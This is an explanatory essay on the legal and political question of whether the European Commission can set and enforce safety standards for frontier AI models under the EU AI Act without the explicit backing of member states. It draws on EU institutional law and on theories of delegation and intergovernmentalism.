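# Whether supranational regulators can set frontier AI safety standards without the explicit backing of member states

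## Who decides on frontier AI rules in the European Union

A supranational regulator is a body above national governments whose rules or decisions bind firms or states without a separate national decision each time. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Commission is the only full example of a supranational regulator for frontier AI. It supervises the developers of these models under the AI Act, an EU law of 2024. Whether the Commission can set safety standards for them without the explicit backing of the EU's 27 member states is both a legal and a political question. Explicit backing means a recorded act of support, such as a vote, a favourable opinion or a ratification, and does not include a government's failure to object.

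Other international bodies have written a good deal about AI, but their texts do not bind developers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analysed 13 documents that the EU, the United Nations, the Council of Europe and several other bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. The paper uses "supranational" more loosely, for any body that represents the interests of several countries. The AI Act was the only regulation in the set. The recommendations of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, commit governments politically but place no legal duty on companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but as of March 2026 no signatory had ratified it. An EU regulation, by contrast, binds private companies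 directly, and national parliaments do not have to pass anything first.

### The institutions and the limits of their powers

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. Each member state nominates one commissioner, but the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. In the Council of the European Union, national ministers vote on EU laws on behalf of their governments. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly. For most laws, including the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text.

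Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and they keep the rest. Every EU law therefore has to name the treaty article it rests on. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces, names Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data, and Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. The Council votes on laws based on Article 114 by qualified majority, so a single government cannot block them.

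Neither article mentions AI. The EU has authority over frontier AI as a product sold in its market. This gives it leverage over American and Chinese developers who want European customers, but much less over what happens before a model reaches the market. The treaties also leave national security to each member state, which matters because frontier AI has military and intelligence uses.

Two further bodies, the AI Office and the AI Board, deal specifically with AI. The Commission provided for the Office in a decision of January 2024, before the AI Act became law, and the Act itself established the Board. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. A decision by the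 AI Office is therefore legally a Commission decision, and no board of national regulators sits between the two.

Under Article 65 of the AI Act, each member state sends one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of these representatives chairs it. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it runs the secretariat, convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Board mainly advises and coordinates, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites researchers who describe its tasks as limited to those two functions. A Board vote can embarrass the Commission but cannot veto a standard.

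Marcelin calls the arrangement a hybrid. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning finished applications such as software that sorts job candidates or scores exams. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the AI Act is about applications, and commentary on the Act can easily miss this difference. A delay or gap in national enforcement of the rules on recruitment software need not affect the supervision of a frontier model.

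### Which models count as frontier models in EU law

EU law covers the most capable AI models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a subset of general-purpose AI models. It has no category called "frontier AI".

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the rule of thumb that the Commission's guidelines set for judging "significant generality". A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images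 or video. However, a model may lack generality above this threshold or have enough of it below.

Article 3 also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect must come from either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

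The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. The model may have high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The 10^25 threshold remained in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendment of the Act.

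The presumption is rebuttable, and the procedure gives a fair idea of how much the Commission decides by itself:

- The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.
- The developer may argue in the notification that the model nevertheless lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties fall away from the moment it informs the developer.
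- If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

No member state votes at any point in this sequence.

The capability and compute tests can come to cover different models. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and that the figure reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. The threshold was meant to cover a handful of leading developers but could soon cover many models that are not at the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust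 it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

### What the Act asks of developers

Article 53 applies to every company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, these providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results ready for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

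Article 55 contains the safety rules proper and applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ summarises four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
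- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties set no pass mark for evaluations and no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. They rely on words such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art", and whoever decides what those words require sets the safety standard in practice. Article 53 provides for two kinds of document that can supply this detail. One is a code of practice, which developers have had since July 2025. The other is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer who complies with a harmonised standard has a legal presumption of conformity. A developer who uses neither document must show "alternative adequate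 means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's main powers, as listed in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), are to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For the largest developers, the percentage determines the maximum fine.

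### How the mandate arose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI applications by how dangerous their uses were and had no rules for models that could serve almost any use. Smuha, in an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the later addition of such rules to the rapid spread of generative AI.

The member states moved first. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a version of the law that extended some of the requirements for high-risk applications to general-purpose AI systems. This version left the details to a later implementing act, a binding Commission measure that a committee of member states controls. The Parliament went further in June 2023 and included duties for providers of "foundation models" in its own version. This was then the usual name for large models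 that other companies adapt for their own purposes, though the final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began the same month.

In November 2023 the three largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, tried to change course. They circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023), which also saw the paper, reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the three governments opposed statutory regulation of foundation models and did not want to introduce untested norms. France and Germany each had a young company in the field to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha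 respectively.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and developers of the most capable models would also have safety duties. A model would be presumed to belong to the second group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The duties were binding and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them, so France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point. But part of their preferred approach survived, since developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. This probably made the deal easier for the French and German governments to accept.

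On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text of the AI Act. It included binding rules on foundation models, which some governments had opposed in November 2023. The Parliament approved the Act in March, the ministers in the Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

This vote is debatable evidence that governments backed the rules on frontier models. The Council voted on a law of 113 articles, most of which have nothing to do with those models, so a government could support the law as a whole while disliking Chapter V, which contains the rules on models. A state may also vote for a text because it expects to lose anyway. Still, a recorded vote on a law is about as explicit as backing gets in the EU, and no government can claim that the Commission took its powers over general-purpose models by stealth. The states had a chance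 to reconsider the Act in 2026, when they amended it. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*.

### Four meanings of "backing"

Much of the disagreement about whether the Commission needs the backing of member states comes from using "backing" to mean several things. Governments can create a regulator's mandate, approve a particular standard, help enforce it, or defend the regulator against political attack. Whether a supranational regulator can set frontier AI safety standards without explicit backing may depend on which of these is meant.

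An EU regulator needs the backing of member states to get a mandate over frontier AI. Under the principle of conferral, the Commission cannot give itself power over AI models, and a law based on Article 114 needs a majority in the Council. The law does not need every state's support, and it still binds governments that are outvoted.

The compute threshold is a good test of who approves a particular standard, because governments have had strong views on it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own firms, and that the Commission could revise the figure independently through a delegated act (a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects). The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. In February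 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, and in July the figure was unchanged.

The Commission has kept the 10^25 threshold in place against the wishes of France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies. This is weaker evidence of its independence than it may seem, because the threshold was in the text that the Council adopted in 2024, so the Commission is relying on backing it already has. Setting a new, stricter threshold over French and German objections would be a much harder test, and the Commission hasn't tried to do so.

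Governments can also influence a standard without approving it. The Commission took feedback from the member states through the AI Board when it wrote its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, but the states did not vote to adopt them. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

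Enforcing most of the AI Act requires help from member states, which has been slow to arrive. They had to designate their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found 8 of 27 contact points on the Commission's list. The Commission alone supervises frontier models. If it depended on national authorities for this, the delay would severely weaken enforcement. The Commission may, however, lack staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36, days before the enforcement powers began. The law does not oblige the Commission to wait for national authorities, but with so few staff it could well benefit from their experts.

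No article of the AI Act covers how to defend its rules politically, but this may turn out to matter most. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules on high-risk applications, TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cited media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the Act, and that Washington had also raised concerns. A fine against an American developer could bring a trade dispute that would hurt national economies. The Commission can legally issue such a fine without asking the governments, but it might hesitate if it expected them to stay silent or side with the developer. The governments can also rewrite the mandate together with the Parliament, so the Commission has reason to care about their opinion even where it does not need their vote.

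Views differ on what backing EU regulators need from member states to set frontier AI safety standards. One view is that the existing mandate is enough because member states consented to it when they adopted the AI Act, so the Commission can set and enforce standards under the Act without asking them again. A second is that member states must agree to the standards themselves, because rules with such large economic and security consequences will lack legitimacy, and probably compliance, if governments have approved only the general framework. A third is that a coalition of states is enough if its members have the markets, expertise and political will to make developers follow a standard that other governments have not endorsed.

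## The view that the existing mandate is enough

Those who think the existing mandate is enough argue that asking member states to approve each standard would defeat the purpose of delegating. This argument predates frontier AI and comes from political scientists who studied why governments give powers to bodies they cannot easily direct, and how far those bodies can then use them.

### Why governments delegate

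One reason is expertise. *Recital 162*, in the AI Act's preamble, justifies central supervision of general-purpose models as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few national authorities could hire people able to test a frontier model, and it would be wasteful for all 27 member states to try.

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argued that expertise cannot fully explain why legislators delegate, since they write very detailed tax law themselves and ministries can hire consultants. Delegation also saves legislators the trouble of agreeing on details and lets them avoid blame when a policy fails. Majone saw some merit in both explanations, but he thought neither accounted for why European governments had rarely delegated in the past and did so often by the 1990s. He thought the main reason was the need for credible commitment.

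An elected government cannot bind its successor, so its long-term promises are hard to trust. Majone's main example is public utilities. A company that has built a water network cannot move the pipes elsewhere, so politicians may be tempted to force its prices below cost. Investors who expect this will build too little. According to one history that Majone cites, nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 because investors could not trust cities to leave prices alone.

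If several governments agree to fine polluters and each enforces the agreement at home, each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms. The others will struggle to notice because enforcement involves so much judgement. Giving supervision to the Commission makes the governments' promise more believable.

Probably the best argument for relying on the existing mandate is that requiring fresh consent from governments for every standard would bring back the temptation to favour domestic developers, which delegation was supposed to remove. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider when they opposed binding rules in 2023. If national authorities judged whether their own developers' safety measures were "adequate", governments elsewhere would have good reason to distrust their judgment.

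Still, the analogy with utilities is imperfect. A government that cuts water prices after a company has invested is usually breaking a promise for short-term gain. One that changes its mind about AI standards may be doing the same, or it may have learned something, since the technology changes within months. A regulator that governments cannot easily direct will resist them in both cases.

Governments also seem reluctant to give up control completely. Franchino (2002) tested Majone's ideas on 601 provisions of EU legislation, separating powers that governments had delegated for efficiency from those they had delegated for credibility. If governments delegate to limit their own discretion, one would expect them to put fewer constraints on the Commission when they delegate for credibility. Franchino generally found that they put more constraints on it in those cases.

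The Commission may also be a poor choice for this role. Majone noted that many commissioners are politicians who will return to careers at home, so they find national pressure hard to resist. Majone (2000) warned that the Commission's growing politicisation threatened its credibility, and proposed giving more power to independent European agencies. *Don't abandon our values*, a recent IAPP opinion article, similarly suggests a digital enforcement agency for the AI Act and related laws, on the grounds that member states and the Commission will probably both hesitate for political reasons. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it lacks the insulation from politics that Majone's theory calls for.

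Majone also argues that standards can be legitimate without the consent of governments. Elected politicians, in his view, can transfer their powers to a regulator but not their legitimacy. The EU's supranational bodies have to protect citizens' treaty rights even when most governments would prefer otherwise, so their legitimacy cannot rest on governments' approval. He would have regulators earn it by giving reasons for their decisions, letting the public participate and accepting review by the courts. On this account, a Commission that sets AI standards without a vote needs better procedures, and a vote would not replace them.

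### How much room the regulator has

Majone explains why governments delegate but says less about what happens when they dislike the result. In *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, Pollack (1997) asked whether member states still dominated the EU or whether the Commission had escaped their control. He found that it varies. A supranational body has more freedom when governments disagree with each other, when they need a large majority to punish it, when it knows more than they do, and when allies outside government will defend it. In *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, Pollack (1999) found that governments had given EU institutions new powers in that treaty but had attached elaborate controls.

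*The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) models how voting rules affect this freedom. The regulator moves first by deciding how to apply a law. Governments then leave the decision alone or pass new legislation to overturn it. The example has seven governments with different views on European integration, but it works equally well for the strictness of a safety standard.

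Suppose seven governments, numbered 1 to 7, each prefer the strictness level matching their number, and the closer a level is to their own, the better they like it. Five must agree to overturn the regulator. If the regulator sets level 5, governments 1 to 4 would like something looser, but they are one vote short. If it sets level 6, government 5 joins them and they can overturn it. Similarly, four governments want something stricter than level 3, which is too few, but five want something stricter than level 2. The regulator can therefore set any level from 3 to 5 without being overturned.

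| Votes needed to overturn the regulator | Levels it can hold | What a regulator that prefers 7 can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 7 (simple majority) | 4 only | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 1 to 7 | 7 |

A regulator has more freedom when governments find it harder to act together. This is why Tsebelis and Garrett expected the move from unanimity to majority voting in the 1980s to reduce the discretion of the Commission and the EU's Court, even though it made the EU as a whole more effective.

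The example also shows that a regulator needs little support. At level 5, three governments out of seven are enough to protect the standard, and they can do so without endorsing it publicly, as long as they don't join a majority to overturn it. In the real Council, abstaining has the same effect, because a qualified majority needs votes in favour. With 27 member states, that means at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the population. France, Germany and Italy would have to find at least twelve others to loosen a standard they disliked.

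However, a regulator that prefers level 7 has to settle for 5, so it must pay attention to governments in the middle even though it never asks for their votes. The model supports acting without explicit backing, but not acting against the wishes of nearly all governments.

The Parliament usually gives the Commission more freedom to set standards, because amending the AI Act requires a majority there as well as a qualified majority in the Council. Suppose the Parliament, treated as a single actor, prefers level 6. Five governments would like to loosen a standard at level 6, but the Parliament would block them, so the Commission can keep a standard anywhere from 3 to 6. It would lose this extra freedom if the Parliament's views moved towards those of the governments in the middle.

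The Commission's near-monopoly on proposing EU laws could expand this room further. In the simple case without the Parliament, if the regulator has set level 6 and five governments want something looser, they cannot vote until the Commission makes a proposal. If the Commission could refuse forever, it could hold level 6, or even level 7, and the voting rule would no longer matter. Tsebelis and Garrett did not think it had this power, because it had to make a proposal when the Council or the Parliament requested one. The current treaty lets the Commission decline if it explains why, though refusing a determined majority would hurt it politically.

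The outcome of a Commission proposal depends on who can change it. If governments could only accept or reject the text, the Commission could propose level 5.9, and the five governments would accept because it is slightly better for them than 6. If five governments can rewrite the text, they can lower the level to about 5. The procedure for the AI Act is closer to the second case, since the Council and the Parliament can together overrule the Commission in the final stage. The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws therefore protects it best as long as it proposes no changes to the law. It gave up much of that protection in November 2025, when it proposed amending the Act.

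In its simple form, the model assumes that governments know each other's positions and can pass new laws easily. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, which suggests the Commission has more room than the model implies. But governments also care about trade and security, not only strictness, and may trade votes on one subject for votes on another. Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, objected that the article offered something much more limited than the unified model of EU politics it promised, and misrepresented other research. The model also covers only what governments can overturn, while the Court of Justice can annul a Commission decision that goes beyond the Act, regardless of how many governments support it.

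### Whether the market does the rest

A regulator also needs developers to comply, and most frontier developers are outside the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2012 article and a 2020 book that the EU can often regulate companies worldwide through its market alone. She called this the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and if running two versions of a product costs more than running one, it will follow those rules everywhere.

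Bradford set out five conditions. The market must be large, and the regulator must have the capacity to enforce rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and companies must find it impractical to split their products by region.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the Act was still under negotiation. They expected parts of the EU's rules to affect companies' behaviour abroad and to influence other countries' laws. The effect on companies depended largely on how early in development they would have to create a separate European version, because adding a notice to a European website costs little, while training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive.

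This suggests that safety duties for frontier models should take effect beyond the regulator's jurisdiction more readily than some other duties. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities, or secures its weights against theft, has done so for every country where it sells the model. But developers can still offer a model in some regions and not others. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The model itself stayed the same, but Europeans would get it later or not at all.

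Earlier evidence from data protection is also mixed. Jens Frankenreiter's *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022) examined the privacy policies of American online services after the EU's data protection regulation took effect and found that many services did not extend European protections to American users. Privacy rights are easier to vary by region than model testing is, so this finding is a stronger objection to the Brussels effect in general than to its use for frontier safety.

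Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more serious problem. WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported in July 2026 that the EU relies heavily on American software companies. If the Commission blocked a leading model, European businesses that used it would suffer and would probably complain to their own governments. The developer's government can also retaliate. In September 2025, the *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* urged the Commission to stand firm after President Trump threatened tariffs and export controls over rules for American technology companies.

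The market argument also depends on the legal one. Developers face a single European market because EU law applies in every member state, and no government can exempt a model from the Act to attract investment. If governments could grant such exemptions, the Commission would lose much of its leverage.

### Who wants the Commission to act on its mandate

The clearest recent statement of this view came in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" and to make full use of those over models with systemic risk. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre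 in Pavia whose director also signed.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the letter's signatories argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She said cyber risks were a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control because there had been no visible warning.

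This is close to Majone's argument, except that Majone wanted governments to show that they would not interfere, while the signatories wanted the Commission to show that it would act. They took its legal powers for granted, but their letter suggests that they were less sure it would use them.

Some members of the Parliament had already used the mandate to criticise the Commission for doing too little. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), negotiators of the AI Act objected that a draft of the Code of Practice made it voluntary to assess and mitigate certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said the lawmakers had never intended this. In their view, the mandate gave the Commission the power to act but also set a minimum for what it had to do.

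Others also support using the Act as it stands. In July 2025, 52 organisations, academics and other experts asked the Commission to enforce the law instead of delaying or reopening it, as EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) reported. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, has also called for strong enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

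Virkkunen takes a similar position on the law, saying in October 2026 that the EU had enough tools to deal with the risks of AI systems escaping control (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). She argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. She has an interest in defending the law she enforces, but her statement shows that the Commission is not waiting for a new mandate.

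Most of these supporters are not governments. This does not affect the Commission's legal authority, and Pollack's work suggests that outside allies can help a supranational body resist pressure. But researchers and campaigners cannot vote in the Council, and only some of the letter's signatories can vote in the Parliament.

### Whether governments can take the power back

The main objection is that governments can withdraw the powers they delegated, so the Commission never really acts without their backing.

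Supporters can reply that withdrawal is difficult. Governments that dislike a standard need a proposal from the Commission, a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament. Governments that find the standard about right, or too loose, have no reason to help them. Even a successful amendment could take a year or more, during which the standard remains in force and developers may release several generations of models.

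Governments have easier ways to apply pressure. Majone lists appointments and budgets, as well as legislation, among their controls over regulators. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, but Soares reported that the posts were subject to the 2027 EU budget procedure, in which the Council and the Parliament both have a say. Because the enforcement team is small, refusing to fund more staff could weaken supervision without any change to the Act.

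The Commission may also hold back before anyone threatens it. Tsebelis and Garrett thought that the EU's Court was generally reluctant to act in areas that governments consider central to their sovereignty, because it feared losing power. Intergovernmentalists, who think national governments largely determine EU policy, would expect the same of the Commission. The difficulty of withdrawing a mandate is a good answer to fears of sudden repeal, but a much weaker answer to concerns about this kind of caution. Such caution is hard to detect because a regulator that drops an idea early leaves little evidence. For example, the Commission has not tightened the compute threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it saw no need to or expected too much resistance.

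## The view that member states must agree to the standards

People who want member states to agree to each standard argue that a standard governments don't support will be ineffective, because they have many ways to undermine it. They also argue that it will be illegitimate even if it works, because unelected officials had no right to set it. These claims are independent, because a standard could reduce risk and still be undemocratic, and one that every parliament in Europe approved could still be ineffective if nobody funded its enforcement.

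### Whether EU officials change what governments decide

The claim about effectiveness draws on liberal intergovernmentalism, a theory of European integration from the 1990s. According to this theory, governments first work out what they want, mainly in response to economic interests at home. They then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they give powers to common institutions so that everyone keeps to the bargain. If the theory is right, the Commission would probably not get stricter AI standards than the main governments wanted.

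Andrew Moravcsik, the theory's main proponent, tested part of it in *A New Statecraft?* (1999) by examining whether supranational officials had changed the outcome of five major negotiations between the 1950s and 1991. Governments had to agree unanimously and the officials had no vote, so the officials could influence the outcome only through ideas and information. They might make a proposal, broker a compromise or rally interest groups behind a deal.

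Earlier studies had often picked a successful negotiation, noted that a Commission president was active in it, and concluded that he had influenced the outcome. As a control, Moravcsik checked whether governments had made the same proposals or brokered the same compromises themselves, which would make the official redundant. He also compared what the officials wanted with what the governments agreed to.

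| Negotiation | What supranational officials wanted | What governments agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty of Rome, 1955–57 | Jean Monnet promoted an atomic energy body and opposed the common market until late | Both, though the atomic energy body had little future |
| Common agricultural policy, 1960s | Low prices, openness to trade, central administration | High prices, protection from imports, decentralised administration |
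| European Monetary System, 1978–79 | Roy Jenkins proposed large transfers to poorer countries | A system to stabilise exchange rates, without those transfers |
| Single European Act, mid-1980s | The Commission and Parliament promoted a single market plan, though Jacques Delors at first preferred other reforms | The single market plan, with more majority voting |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1991 | Delors opposed several German terms for monetary union | German terms on nearly every disputed point |

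Moravcsik found that supranational officials had a significant influence only on the Single European Act. Their influence was secondary even there, since they helped governments reach a broader deal faster but did not shift its terms towards their own preferences. He argued that the Commission was able to put this package together because it bundled nearly 300 measures, from customs forms to food rules, and no national ministry was responsible for all of them. The multinational companies that stood to gain had also barely organised. Governments took over once they understood the plan.

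Officials who went well beyond what governments wanted did badly. In 1991 Delors and others helped organise a radical Dutch draft of the Maastricht Treaty, and the member states voted almost unanimously not to discuss it.

Oran Young, a scholar of international cooperation, praised the article as powerfully argued in *Comment on Andrew Moravcsik* (1999) but was not convinced. According to Moravcsik's reply, *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999), Young thought it overlooked such leaders' main role. Governments can get stuck when they make threats and commit themselves to positions to get better terms, and a skilled outsider can get them moving again. Young pointed to the extreme length of nuclear arms and trade talks, and to failures on climate change and the law of the sea.

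Moravcsik answered that he had tested Young's claim. If Young were right, governments should misjudge each other's aims, fail to suggest compromises, trust EU officials more than one another, and need those officials most when governments disagreed about who would gain. He found none of this in the five cases. He thought long delays usually came from domestic politics. For example, nuclear arms talks lasted for years and then finished almost at once when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims.

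I find Moravcsik more convincing on the EU than on international talks in general. He warned that EU governments were few, well staffed and used to negotiating with each other, so they might need less help than the nearly 200 governments in some other organisations. The five negotiations he studied also all ended in agreement. He pointed out that each included many failed proposals. These help to show who shaped the deals, but not whether a better mediator would have saved a failed negotiation.

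The bigger problem is that setting AI standards is not a treaty negotiation. Moravcsik deliberately left out the Commission's formal powers and said his analysis would need changes to explain daily administration. He also thought governments had created those powers mainly to make their commitments credible, a view close to Majone's. His findings suggest that the Commission could not have persuaded governments to give it a mandate over frontier AI, and would struggle to persuade them to broaden it. They offer little evidence on whether it can use the mandate it has.

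The history of the AI Act only partly fits Moravcsik's theory. Governments agreed on rules for general-purpose models before the Parliament did, as he would expect. But France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, then failed to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. None of them had a veto, as each would have had in the negotiations he studied.

### How governments can weaken a regulator

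A regulator with formal powers does not have to persuade governments, but it needs money, staff and information, and governments supply some of each.

In budget negotiations, a government that dislikes strict supervision can oppose new posts at the AI Office on the grounds of saving money, without having to say anything about AI.

Governments cannot dismiss a European commissioner over a decision they dislike, but a commissioner who wants a second term must be nominated again by their home government, which gives them a reason to avoid a public fight. Walter Hallstein, the first Commission president, had to resign after he challenged French President Charles de Gaulle over how to finance the agricultural policy.

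National governments can second civil servants to the Commission for a few years while continuing to employ them. Seconded staff must serve the Commission's interests, but they know they will return to their government. The AI Office has few people who can evaluate models, so even a handful of experts from national cybersecurity agencies could substantially increase its capacity, and governments decide whether to send them.

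**Information.** Regulators can better judge whether a model helps attackers if they know what attackers can already do. Intelligence services hold much of this knowledge, and the EU treaties let a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. I think this could become the most important of these controls for frontier AI, since the Commission has no intelligence service of its own.

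Governments can most easily threaten to amend a law when it is already open for amendment, as the AI Act was from November 2025 to June 2026. A government that wants to threaten the Act's rules on frontier models now has to get the Commission to reopen them.

One government can withhold its experts and intelligence, but it cannot cut the AI Office's budget or amend the Act alone. In 1965, France under de Gaulle did paralyse much of the Community alone by boycotting its meetings for six months. The other governments ended the crisis by accepting that a state could block decisions that affected its vital interests. A similar boycott today would do less to protect a frontier developer, because the Commission can investigate and fine developers without the Council meeting.

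A standard can probably last without every government's approval. It would be much harder to sustain if most governments withheld the staff and information the regulator needs, which they could do without voting on the standard.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose tests suggest that a new model slightly raises the chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon. Better tests can make the estimate more precise, but they cannot settle whether the model's benefits for medicine or the economy are worth the risk. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about this, and in a democracy they usually leave such disagreements to politicians they can vote out.

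Standards for frontier AI also affect industrial policy and security. A demanding testing regime may cost a small European developer proportionately more than a large American one. Blocking a model may protect the public from misuse, but it may also deny European companies a tool their competitors have. The best reason to give national governments a say is that voters are likely to hold them responsible for the results.

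The EU AI Act already leaves some decisions about AI safety to member states, since it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. But a developer may sell the same general-purpose model to a defence ministry and to the public, so military and civilian uses are harder to separate for frontier models than for a targeting system.

In practice, developers make much of the first judgement about acceptable risk. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code must describe the criteria they use to accept systemic risks. The Commission then has to decide whether those criteria are good enough, without any elected body voting on how much risk is acceptable.

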